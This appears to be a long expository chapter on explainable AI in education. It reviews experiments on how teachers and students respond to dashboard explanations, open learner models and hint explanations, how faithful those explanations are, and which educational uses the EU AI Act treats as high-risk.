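A teacher who opens a dashboard usually has to decide something soon, such as whether to speak to a student, change a grade or ignore a warning. The screen has room for only a few lines of explanation, and developers have to choose which question to answer, how to word the answer, and what the teacher can do if it seems wrong. Experiments so far suggest that explanations can raise trust without improving decisions, so teachers' approval is a poor guide to these choices.

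### Which question the screen answers

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) sorts explanations by the question each one answers. The first five rows of this table apply its types to the invented student with a 70 per cent risk. The last row adds a question any teacher would want to ask.

| Question | Answer for the invented student |
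|---|---|
| How does the model work? | It uses late work and quiz marks, and raises the risk most when both are bad |
| Why 70 per cent? | Compared with a student with no signs, late work added 35 points and low quiz marks 25 |
| Why not 20 per cent, as I expected from the quiz marks? | Because the work was late |
| What if the student watched every video? | The estimate would still be 70 per cent |
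| How could the estimate fall below the 50 per cent warning line? | With punctual work, or with better quiz marks |
| How sure is the model? | If its estimates are accurate, about 70 in 100 such students fail |

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recommends that designers find out which questions users have before choosing explanation methods. Feature attributions can answer "why", and counterfactuals can answer "how could it change". A developer who starts from SHAP, a feature attribution method, because it is available will build a "why" screen, even if teachers mostly want to know what would change the estimate. EAB's Navigate, for example, lists positive and negative influencers, but an adviser can't tell from the list what the estimate would be if one of them changed.

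A decision tree that imitates the model could answer "why", "why not" and "what if" questions, but *Questioning the AI* (2020) notes that the tree may not cover some cases. For "what if" questions, rerunning the real model with the changed input gives the exact answer.

The heading also matters, because a why-question presupposes the fact it asks about, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out. "Why is this student at risk?" presupposes that the student is at risk, which a teacher may doubt. The heading "Why did the model estimate 70 per cent?" avoids this by presupposing only that the model made that estimate.

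*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* reports that people trust a system more, and are more satisfied with it, when it gives counterfactuals than when it gives reasons of the form "A because of B". But both kinds of explanation help people equally to predict what the system will do, so asking teachers which kind they prefer isn't enough to choose between them.

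### Educators and a falsified explanation

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) tested whether experienced teachers would notice if an explanation were wrong. They interviewed 26 university educators in science and technology, used the first five interviews to refine the study, and analysed the other 21.

Each educator imagined teaching one of a pair of real courses. Ten saw a programming course taught in two ways, online and as a *flipped classroom*, in which students watch the lectures before class. Eleven saw two online courses, in numerical analysis and geomatics. The researchers had trained a neural network on each course to predict which students would pass. They showed the educators three unlabelled charts of the features that mattered most to its predictions and said that all three came from state-of-the-art methods.

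Two of the charts came from LIME and SHAP. The researchers made the third deliberately false by taking a contrastive explanation and switching features from signs of passing to signs of failing. They asked the educators which chart they agreed with most.

| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the falsified chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
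| Programming, online | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Numerical analysis | 6 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 11 (45.5%) |
| Geomatics | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 (about 18%) |

Altogether, the falsified chart got 12 of the 42 choices. If the educators had picked at random, it would have got about 14.

Only 3 of the 21 educators chose the same method for both courses. Some inconsistency is to be expected, because they couldn't see which method had produced which chart, and a method can produce a convincing chart for one course and an odd one for another. In the group that judged numerical analysis and geomatics, nobody chose LIME for numerical analysis and nobody chose SHAP for geomatics, so the one person who chose the same method twice must have chosen the falsified chart both times.

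Swamy and colleagues suggest that educators trusted the explanations that matched their existing beliefs. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Before seeing the charts, the educators picked the features they thought most important, and these agreed with the chart they later chose in only about 26 per cent of cases. Without the same figure for the charts they rejected, it is hard to tell whether their beliefs affected their choices.

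Although the educators disagreed about the explanations, 18 of the 21 (85.71 per cent) suggested at least one way to improve a course. They did so while looking at a different display, which showed the features whose importance differed most between the two courses. Their ideas included reordering the material, spreading problems more evenly and shortening the videos. An experienced teacher could suggest any of these without data, and the study had no comparison group that saw randomly chosen features. The result therefore shows that educators can find a use for such a display, but they might also find a use for a meaningless one.

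Educators with technical backgrounds, some of whom had taught online courses, preferred a false explanation on 12 occasions. This shows that it happens, but the study is too small to show how often. A result of 5 people out of 11, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 17 and 77 per cent, so the differences between the courses may be chance. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, and the charts showed averages for whole courses rather than explanations for individual students. Nobody had checked that the LIME and SHAP charts were faithful either. The safest conclusion is that developers can't rely on teachers to catch an unfaithful explanation by reading it.

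### Reasons a teacher can check against the work

Teachers can judge an explanation better if they can compare it with something they know, such as the student's answers. In the study of *LearnLens* (2025), a dashboard for science classes, teachers were confident in the AI when it summarized students' responses or found gaps in them. They were sceptical when it went beyond the responses, for instance by recommending changes to lesson plans. This seems sensible, since teachers can check a summary against the responses.

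Subject-specific explanations also seem easier to understand. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) showed each of 41 working chemistry teachers several kinds of explanation, so the comparison didn't depend on which teachers were in which group. Explanations based on the subject were easier to understand than those based on the data. Teachers who understood an explanation better tended to trust the system more and to accept its recommendations.

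The study measured teachers' understanding, trust and acceptance, but not the quality of their decisions. Acceptance is no substitute, because a teacher who accepts a bad recommendation counts the same as one who accepts a good one. The link between understanding and trust is a correlation, and teachers who already liked the software may have rated it highly on everything.

An earlier pilot explored such explanations for Grouper, a dashboard in PETEL, a learning platform for science classes. Grouper sorts students into groups with similar patterns of right and wrong answers. A table shows how each group did on each question. A cell is green if more than 70 per cent of the group answered correctly, red if fewer than 50 per cent did, and yellow in between. Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron (2024), in *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, added a ranking of the questions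 that best distinguished the groups and showed mock-ups to 12 teachers.

The ranking comes from applying SHAP to a second model, which was trained to predict each student's group from the answers. This model predicted the group the software had assigned for about 92 per cent of new students. For the other 8 per cent, the ranking explains a grouping that the software didn't make.

The ranking could also mislead because it didn't show whether a group had answered the questions correctly. In a chemistry activity, questions 9, 6, 8 and 5 were the most important for two different groups. One group had mostly answered them correctly, and the other had mostly got 9, 8 and 5 wrong. A bar chart of importance would look nearly the same for both groups, despite their opposite results. Some teachers preferred a different format, and one asked for a sentence saying that most of this group had answered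 the question correctly and the other groups had not. That would solve the problem, because the teacher could see how the group had answered and check it in the table.

A correct description of a group can still be wrong about an individual student. For example, up to 30 per cent of the students in a green cell got the question wrong. A teacher choosing an exercise for one student needs to see that student's answers next to the group's colours.

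A student's finished work sometimes won't contain enough for an instructor to check an estimate of the student's understanding. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) observes that much of students' reasoning now takes place in conversations with AI, which their instructors often can't see. A screen that explains the estimate may then need to link to the relevant part of the conversation, which raises questions about students' privacy.

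### When a readable estimate doesn't help

Interpretable models give an explicit estimate of each skill, which should help teachers decide what to assign next. Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025) tested this assumption in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* by comparing Bayesian knowledge tracing with two other models. Performance factors analysis estimates a skill by adding up past successes and failures with fixed weights. Deep knowledge tracing uses a neural network to predict the chance of success on each task, without estimating skill.

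The students were simulated and had to learn two skills by doing four kinds of tasks. In the first part of the study, software chose every task using one of the models. In the second, 12 university teachers chose the tasks and decided when to stop. The subject was space travel for camels, so that nobody could draw on real teaching knowledge. Every screen showed past answers and the predicted chance of success on each task. The screens for the two readable models also had a graph of the skill estimates.

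| Model | Tasks until mastery, software choosing (median) | Tasks until mastery, teachers choosing (median) | Sessions that teachers ended before mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6 | 8 | 16% |
| Performance factors analysis | 6 | 7 | 5% |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 14 | 7 | 3% |

The software did far better with the readable models, but the teachers did not. Their students reached mastery slightly sooner with the neural network than with Bayesian knowledge tracing. That difference barely passed a one-sided statistical test and went against the researchers' prediction, so it is best to treat the results as about equal.

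Teachers nevertheless rated the readable models higher. They gave each of them about 60 out of 100 for usability, compared with about 50 for the neural network, and also reported better understanding and, for performance factors analysis, more trust. Khalid and colleagues measured teachers' decisions as well as their opinions, which Feldman-Maggor and colleagues did not, and found that the two did not match.

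The early stops may help explain why. Each teacher ran three sessions per model, so 16 per cent is about six of 36 sessions. The graph for Bayesian knowledge tracing tended to be too optimistic, and teachers who believed it would stop too soon. If that is what happened, the graph was faithful to the model but still led to worse decisions. The researchers also consider whether the graphs overloaded the teachers or the teachers misread them.

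These teachers had fairly little experience, and real students would have given them much more information than right and wrong answers. The experiment is still a reason for developers not to assume that adding a graph of a skill estimate will help. They should at least check the estimates against later test results and show a range when the estimate is uncertain.

### How closely people read

An explanation can't help a teacher who doesn't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict which university students would drop out, so that those most in need could get extra support. The analysis covered 283 participants. For each of 15 students, participants first made a prediction from the student's data, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no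 explanation or with one in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

Participants took a median of 5.9 seconds to give their final answer. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to pick the wrong option, and 87 per cent of those who passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen, so most had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants took about half as long when the AI agreed with them.

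Many teachers are likely to miss a caveat such as "this list is incomplete" if it appears inside the explanation, particularly when the software confirms what they already think. Designers should therefore put important limits in the first line.

Explanations persuaded some participants to change their answers, even when the AI was wrong. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched 48 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who followed right suggestions 77 per cent of the time and wrong ones 73 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent, about what participants would have scored by always following the AI, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

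The formats weren't all tested under the same conditions. The groups with no explanation or with highlighting took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance and calculated explanations to fit them. The text and bar-chart groups saw the output of a real model. That change could explain some of the difference in results between formats. The participants also weren't teachers, and a teacher who knows the student may read more carefully.

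### Over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following a wrong suggestion, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults. The participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which mostly means praising effort rather than talent. They made 20 judgements with each version of the screen, and the AI was wrong on four of them. This table compares the AI's verdict alone with its verdict plus a few sentences of reasons.

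| | Tutors, verdict only | Tutors, with reasons | Others, verdict only | Others, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Errors when the AI was right | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Judgements correct overall | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Seconds per judgement | 5.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. They took longer to read and didn't significantly improve accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on reliance. With every screen, both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time.

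The first row overstates the AI's influence, because these were hard cases. Even tutors who saw no AI verdict got 52 per cent of them wrong. Seeing the verdict raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points, and seeing the reasons raised it by another 9.

This persuasion can do more harm than good if the AI is wrong too often. Showing tutors the AI's reasons raised their error rate by 9 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when it was right. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, adding reasons would make tutors less accurate whenever the AI was right less than about 64 per cent of the time. That is a rough estimate from one task, but a warning system could easily fall below it. In the hypothetical system for a physics exam, 37.5 per cent of the warnings were correct.

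Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices*, a vendor's summary of research, reports that explanations in ordinary language improved educators' feedback and satisfaction, but that the gain in grading accuracy was not statistically significant.

Teachers may correct a score less if they are told that an AI assigned it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that a person had assigned it and others that an AI had. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that after teachers revised scores that were too harsh, the remaining unfairness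 was 22 per cent larger when the label was "AI". This difference is relative, so it could be a small number of marks. But the experiment was large and randomized and used real teachers, so it is the best evidence here that a teacher's review will not reliably remove an automated scorer's mistakes.

### One message, rewritten

Suppose a dashboard shows this message about the invented student: "High risk: 70%. This student is failing because of poor engagement. Causes: late work, low quiz marks, few videos watched. Suggested action: assign the missed videos." The only button is "Assign videos".

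| Original | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk: 70%" | It leaves out what the risk is and how reliable such estimates are | "Estimated chance of failing this course: 70%. Of past students with similar estimates, about 7 in 10 failed." |
| "This student is failing because of poor engagement" | It states a prediction as a fact and adds a motive that isn't in the data | "The model gave this estimate because the record shows both late work and low quiz marks." |
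| "Causes: late work, low quiz marks, few videos watched" | The model ignores videos, and nothing here establishes a cause | "With punctual work, the model would have estimated 20%. With better quiz marks, 30%. With both, 10%." |
| "Suggested action: assign the missed videos" | The model provides no evidence that this would help | "The record doesn't show why the work was late. Ask the student before deciding how to help." |
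| One button, "Assign videos" | The teacher has no way to disagree | "Open the assignments and quizzes", "Correct the record", "Dismiss this warning" |

A developer can honestly include the sentence about past students only after checking it. If the model's estimates are too high, the screen should give the real proportion or leave the sentence out.

The new message is longer, and teachers may skip much of it. A designer could show only the estimate, the two reasons and the advice to ask the student, and put the three "would have" figures behind a click. Several of the educators Swamy and colleagues interviewed wanted that kind of detail to be available on request. The advice to ask the student should stay on the first screen, because readers find it hard not to infer a cause. The same educators struggled with the idea that time spent on videos could matter to a prediction even if watching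 more didn't lead to success. A general disclaimer about causation probably wouldn't change that, but giving teachers something specific to find out might.

### Overruling the software

The two buttons for disagreeing have different purposes. If the gradebook marked work late because it missed the student's extension, "Correct the record" should let the teacher mark the work as excused, then rerun the model. If the record is right but the teacher knows something the model can't take into account, "Dismiss this warning" should remove the warning and leave the data alone. If teachers could only dismiss warnings, the false late mark would remain and could trigger another warning next week.

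Changing a grade the software suggests also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a teacher can accept a grade with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, more wrong grades will go uncorrected. A short, optional box for the teacher's reason is a reasonable compromise.

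For important grades, the software could hide its score until the teacher has entered one. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their own choice, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's. Hiding the score could protect teachers from bad suggestions, but it could also make them ignore good ones, and teachers lose much of the time the software would save them. It makes most sense for a sample of the work, or for grades close to a pass mark.

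Many teachers already see automated grades as a first draft. An engineering teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compared the tool to a new teaching assistant and still made the final grading decisions. But teachers who have the final say can still miss errors, even if they correct some. In a trial of FeedbackWriter, which suggests feedback on essays, teaching assistants agreed with 88 per cent of the AI's rubric judgements and corrected the other 12 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*. Students who got this feedback revised their essays better than those who got feedback from humans alone, which is good evidence that the system was useful. However, the correction rate doesn't show how many errors the assistants missed. If the AI was wrong 12 per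 cent of the time, they may have caught every error, but if it was wrong 25 per cent of the time, they missed at least half.

A vendor can test whether explanations help teachers tell the software's mistakes from its sound judgements. It could give volunteer teachers a set of fictional students, some with false warnings or wrong grades, and count how many errors the teachers correct and how many sound judgements they overturn. It would run the test with and without the explanations and compare the results.

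## Screens for students

### Open learner models

Students can see some of the same estimates as their teachers through an open learner model. The usual display is a row of skill bars that grow or shrink as the student answers questions, but some systems let the student do more than look. Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis (2018), in *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning*, distinguish three kinds:

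- In a *scrutable* model, the student can see the estimate.
- In a *negotiable* model, the student and the software work out the estimate together.
- In an *editable* model, the student can change the estimate directly.

There are two arguments for giving students models they can inspect. The first is that an explanation is often part of the lesson, because students have to understand why an answer was wrong or why the software rates a topic as unlearned. The second is that students who don't trust a tutor may ignore its advice. The first argument seems stronger. Trust helps only if the advice is good, whereas a student who can see which answers lowered a skill rating can correct the mistakes or dispute the rating.

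Conati and colleagues describe a negotiable model by Mabbott and Bull in which a student who disagrees with an estimate can propose a different one. The software responds with evidence, such as earlier answers that suggest a misconception. A student who still disagrees can try to change the estimate by answering a set of targeted questions. Showing this evidence faithfully would be easy with Bayesian knowledge tracing, but with a neural network, a post-hoc method would have to pick out the answers and might pick the wrong ones.

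Two studies summarized in the same paper found that open learner models helped. TARDIS coaches young people for job interviews with simulated recruiters, then shows them charts of their voice, gestures and eye contact. In a trial with 28 people aged 16 to 18, the half who saw the charts improved significantly in key interview behaviours. Long and Aleven's algebra tutor asks students to rate their own skills before it shows them its skill bars, and the students who used it learned more. Neither study isolates the effect of the display, because human coaches also used the TARDIS charts in follow-up sessions, and rating your own skills may help even if you never see the bars. Skill bars also don't show how the software made its estimates, so these studies support showing students the model more than explaining it.

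Students may not want full control. In Mabbott and Bull's comparison, students liked the editable version least because they didn't trust their own judgement and expected help from the software. Conati and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

### Steering the software

Students may want harder exercises without claiming to know more, but a control for requesting them can easily fail to separate the two. Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023), in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, tested such a control on Wiski, a Belgian platform for practising mathematics. Wiski gives every student and exercise a rating, as in chess, and recommends exercises that the student has about a 70 per cent chance of getting right. At those odds, a correct answer adds 48 points to the student's rating, and a wrong one takes off 112 because it is less expected.

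After every two exercises, students could move a slider to ask for easier or harder ones. The slider changed the student's rating by up to 10 per cent. For a student rated 1,500, that is up to 150 points, about as much as three correct answers would change it. A student who only wanted easier exercises for an evening would therefore lower the software's estimate of their ability. The researchers also warn that students could raise their ratings to mislead an inattentive teacher.

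In one study, researchers randomly divided 76 students aged 12 to 17 into three groups and analysed the 71 who completed the questionnaire. One group had no slider, one had a slider, and one had the slider and a chart showing how their answers and their use of the slider had each changed their rating. The slider alone had no detectable effect on trust. Students who also saw the chart scored 0.78 points higher than either of the other groups on a seven-point question about trust. They also rated the platform as more transparent.

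Students may have trusted the chart partly because the news was good. Most did well and so saw a rising line, and the trial doesn't show how students would react to a falling one. The trial also provides little evidence about learning. Average ratings rose by 58, 60 and 98 points in the three groups, excluding changes students made with the slider, but the differences between groups could be due to chance, and each student did only six exercises.

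In a newer design, described in Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2024), *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, the slider changes only the difficulty of the next exercises, not the student's rating. If a platform lets students edit an estimate, it should show both figures, because a single edited bar would no longer show what the model computed. The screen could read "Your estimate: 80 per cent. The model's estimate: 55 per cent."

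### Trust and use

The hint system with a tab headed "Why am I predicted to be lower learning?" teaches an algorithm for solving puzzles with constraints. Its developers grouped 110 earlier students by how they used the software and how much they learned, then extracted rules describing each group's typical behavior. For example, students who learned less typically used the "Reset" button often. A new student whose behavior matches the rules for that group gets a hint.

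The explanations are fairly detailed. In one example, the student matched none of the rules for the higher-learning group, but matched rules for the lower-learning group with a total weight of 432 out of 1,383, a score of 0.31. The software ranked the possible hints by the weights of the matching rules and chose the one about "Reset", which scored 98, over one that scored 87.

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, tested these explanations with 72 people recruited on a university campus, 47 of whom received hints. Thirty of the 47 could open explanations, and 24 did. Compared with the 17 who had no explanations, those 24 found the hints more helpful, trusted the system more to give appropriate hints, and were more willing to use the hints again. But they did not report a significantly better understanding of why they had received the hints.

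Some of the rise in trust may come from which participants the researchers excluded. They left out the six people who never opened an explanation, three of whom had said they didn't need the hints or wanted to skip them. The group without explanations probably included similar people, but the researchers couldn't identify and remove them.

Students may also follow a recommendation because it comes with any reason at all. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert showed each of 37 Wiski users aged 13 to 18 one of three screens. The first explained that the recommended exercise matched the student's level, predicted how many attempts it would take, and showed how many attempts similar students had needed. The second gave a placebo explanation, "this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The third gave no explanation.

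Real explanations raised trust when the researchers averaged students' answers to several questions on topics such as competence, good intentions and transparency, but not when they asked students directly whether they trusted the recommendations. Students accepted more recommendations with either the real explanation or the placebo than with none. The placebo is true, but it doesn't help a student predict anything about the next exercise, so a higher acceptance rate isn't evidence that a platform's explanations inform anyone. *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation* (2022), an experiment with 281 students at a Japanese high school, found that explanations led to more clicks on recommended quizzes, but more clicks aren't evidence of this either.

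Commercial developers have another reason to count clicks, because they want new users to stay. Santa is a South Korean app that prepares people for the TOEIC, an English test. New users answer 7 to 11 questions, see a page with their estimated score, and decide whether to continue. *AI-Driven Interface Design for Intelligent Tutoring System Improves Student Engagement* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2020) reports two randomized tests that compared versions of this page.

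| Page | Users | Share who paid | Free questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a radar chart | 1,391 | 5.25% | 14.77 |
| With a radar chart | 1,486 | 6.26% | 16.51 |
| With a radar chart (second test) | 9,442 | 5.60% | 15.15 |
| More detailed page (second test) | 9,722 | 6.22% | 16.24 |

The more detailed page added skill levels, recommended lectures and buttons that opened descriptions of the models. The paper reports no significance tests, but by a standard calculation, the first difference in payments could easily be due to chance, and the second is borderline significant. The researchers did not measure trust or learning.

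Kim and colleagues write that they intended the radar chart to "give the feeling" that an AI teacher was analysing users closely. The chart used five measures to compare each user with people at that user's target score. The "Engagement" measure came from a model trained to predict which users would pay. A student who saw a low Engagement value might decide to study harder, without knowing that it was closer to an estimate of how likely they were to pay.

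### Learning

Higher trust in the hint system did not come with more learning. From pre-test to post-test, the 24 people who opened explanations achieved an average of 49 per cent of their possible improvement, compared with 45 per cent for the 17 without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with 276 students in seven classes at a Japanese high school, who practised mathematics over a short holiday. The software recommended quizzes to all of them. It also showed three of the classes its estimate of their mastery of each concept, the difficulty of each quiz, and how much solving it would raise the estimates. Between two school tests, students in those three classes moved up by 0.13 standard deviations relative to their peers, while the others moved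 down by 0.13.

This is weak evidence. The result only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.048), and the two school tests covered different topics. The researchers assigned whole classes but analysed the results as if they had assigned each student separately, so one good teacher could have affected the outcome. They also left out anyone who missed a test or never viewed the recommendations, which removed 35 per cent of the students with explanations and 49 per cent of those without.

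If the effect is real, it didn't come from more practice, because both groups solved about 28 quizzes. Trust wasn't significantly higher either. Dai and colleagues suggest that the explanations made students more aware of their weak concepts, but they didn't measure this.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) report by far the largest effect in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They returned to the hint system and recruited only people who scored low on both conscientiousness and *need for cognition* (the inclination to do demanding mental work). For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and if they closed it within 27 seconds, a message prompted them to reconsider. The other 16 had to open the explanations themselves, and only seven did. The first group looked at explanations for 34 seconds per hint and made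 70 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 7 seconds and 20 per cent for the second group.

Both groups received explanations, so this experiment tests how to deliver them rather than whether to provide them. The difference between the groups is suspiciously large. If it is accurate, a random member of the first group would improve more than a random member of the second about 98 per cent of the time. The earlier study of the same explanations found almost no effect on average, so another team should repeat this experiment before anyone redesigns a tutor based on it.

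The experiments covered earlier don't show whether explanations improve learning when the tutor is built on a language model. The iLLuMinaTE study measured students' attitudes, and Palod and colleagues tested how well people judged answers. A vendor could find out by giving explanations to a randomly chosen group of students and comparing their scores on a later test with those of the other students.

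### Why students need different explanations

A teacher can check the reason "you confuse numerators and denominators" against the student's work, but a student who has that confusion lacks the knowledge to do so. The explanation should therefore point to a particular answer and show the correct working next to it.

Explanations also take time from studying. In the first hint study, people who opened them spent an average of 38.5 seconds on them per hint, which would add up to more than six minutes over ten hints. The time may be worthwhile if the explanations change how people work, but in Bahel and colleagues' second group, the two people who spent the most time on the later pages learned very little.

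Teachers and education experts in the 2024 design study doubted that students need reasons for exercises they have to do anyway. "Students just want to know which exercises they should solve," one said. They preferred *what-if* explanations, which show how the student's level would change after the next exercises.

The 12 students in that study, in grades 7 to 11, mostly agreed. Six of them tried a chart that showed every exercise on a topic as a dot, with the recommended ones close to the student's level. All six found the dots confusing at first. Although the chart was accurate, one student took the dots for other students and wrongly concluded that the software was comparing everyone.

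The other six, all seventh graders, tried the slider. Five liked it best with a what-if chart, and all six skipped or barely glanced at the text above it. The researchers recorded the students' behavior and their opinions of the designs but did not measure learning.

A what-if chart can raise false hopes when, like this one, it shows only what would happen if the student got everything right. A student with a 70 per cent chance on each of three exercises has only a 34 per cent chance of getting all three right. Ooge and colleagues suggest also showing the worst case or the expected change, which would give a more honest picture but probably motivate students less.

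It makes sense to adapt explanations to students' age and reading ability. In the placebo study's design sessions, younger students had more trouble with the histogram of other students' attempts. In the first hint study, good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing. A designer can use shorter sentences, a simpler picture or a spoken version without changing the reasons given.

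The case for adapting explanations to personality is weaker. Conati and colleagues found that less conscientious people tended to learn more with explanations and more conscientious people less. But they tested 11 characteristics, and 11 independent tests have a 43 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Adapting to personality would also mean collecting sensitive information about children. Giving everyone a short explanation, with more detail on request, avoids this, although students who need the detail may not ask for it.

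Giving students bad news is a harder problem. Some people who received a hint could read that the software predicted they would be "lower learning". In an earlier evaluation, the model put 84 per cent of users in the right group, so some of those predictions were probably wrong. The questionnaires covered confusion and distraction but not discouragement. In the steering trial, one student said a progress chart would be handy "to see how bad you are at maths". Ooge and colleagues warned afterwards that frequent falling lines could demotivate students, but they hadn't measured this.

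None of these experiments showed students a forecast that they would fail a course. Such a forecast could be much more discouraging than a falling line. Until someone tests this, it is safer for a teacher to deliver the forecast in a conversation than for an app to send it.

### Softening an explanation without making it false

An explanation can be reworded in a friendlier tone and stay faithful, as long as the reason it gives doesn't change. Mosleh, Devlin and Solaiman (2025), in *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI*, propose using a language model to turn technical explanations into friendly messages. In their example, a SHAP value of −0.3 for algebraic expressions becomes a message telling the student that they spent extra time on the last two algebra problems and will therefore get more practice. The SHAP value contains no information about time,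 so this reason is invented unless the model used time and the developer has checked that it mattered.

Encouraging messages can cause the same problem. One version of the 2024 slider showed messages such as "This level is very low for you." The software chose each message at random from a set that depended only on the slider's position. A student who had just got every exercise wrong could therefore read that they were ready for something harder, as if the software had taken those answers into account. One seventh grader questioned whether the software should recommend harder exercises after mistakes.

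Some simplifications do little harm. In the placebo study, the real explanation was that an exercise matched the student's level, but the software looked for exercises rated 50 points above it. On the usual chess rating scale, that lowers the chance of success from 50 to 43 per cent. Still, "slightly above your level" would have been accurate and just as short.

Explanations have to leave things out. The designers of the hint explanations wanted them to be *sound* (accurate) and *complete* (covering the whole mechanism). When they couldn't have both without overwhelming people, they gave up completeness, leaving out how the software had grouped earlier students and found the rules. Only one person used the button to ask for more.

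A list of true statements can still mislead. A stricter rule is that designers may leave something out as long as the short version doesn't lead students to wrong predictions about the software. The explanation may leave them unsure what would happen to the estimate in some case, but it shouldn't make them confident of the wrong answer.

For the invented student with a 70 per cent risk and a warning line at 50, the rule gives these results:

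| Short version | Acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You got this message because of late work and low quiz marks. Without either one, you would not have got it." | Yes | It omits the percentages, but both predictions are correct |
| "You got this message because of late work." | No | The student would expect better quiz marks to make no difference |
| "You're nearly there. Just watch a few more videos." | No | The model ignores videos, so the estimate would not change |
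| "You seem to find it hard to stay organized." | No | The model has no information about why the work was late |

The first version should also link to the full explanation and let the student report a mistake in the record. It omits the forecast of failure, which is acceptable only if the student can find out that a forecast prompted the message.

A developer can test the rule with a few dozen students of the right age. Half read the short version of the explanation and half read the full one. All of them then predict what would happen to the estimate in several changed cases, with "I don't know" as an option. If readers of the short version choose "I don't know" more often, that version only leaves something out. If they give more wrong answers, it is misleading and needs rewriting.

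## What the law requires, and how a decision is challenged

Two European Union laws give students some right to learn how software contributed to a decision about them. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data. Neither law covers every reason shown on a dashboard or sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

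### Which educational uses are high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which it lists in Annex III. In education, these are systems that decide admissions, assign people to institutions and courses, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests.

The evaluation of learning outcomes is the hardest of these categories to define. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit it to *summative* assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification. A grading system is therefore high-risk if its marks count towards a final result, even if it only proposes them to a teacher. Tutoring systems, software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises, and platforms that give teachers insights into students' progress generally fall outside this category.

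Under the draft, most skill bars, hints and recommended exercises are not high-risk, but the same product can become high-risk depending on how a school uses it. For example, the draft says a learning assistant that reports on students' strengths and weaknesses becomes high-risk when teachers use its reports to help decide grades. The system behind the invented student's 70 per cent risk estimate would probably not be high-risk if the estimate only prompted a conversation, but probably would be if the school used it to move the student to a lower-level class. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk lists tools that recommend beginner, intermediate or advanced classes as examples of high-risk systems.

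The draft's reading of the law may be too narrow. The Annex, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Software that picks the next exercise from a mastery estimate seems to do that. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still decide that some adaptive software is high-risk.

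Kieser and colleagues had asked for a finer classification because they feared that the cost of compliance would discourage schools from using low-stakes tools. The draft largely provides one, but it treats learning analytics as mostly harmless, while they count early-warning systems among the high-stakes tools. Their view seems better for warnings that determine who gets extra help, because a student the software fails to flag could miss that help without ever seeing a decision to contest.

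### What providers must tell schools, and from when

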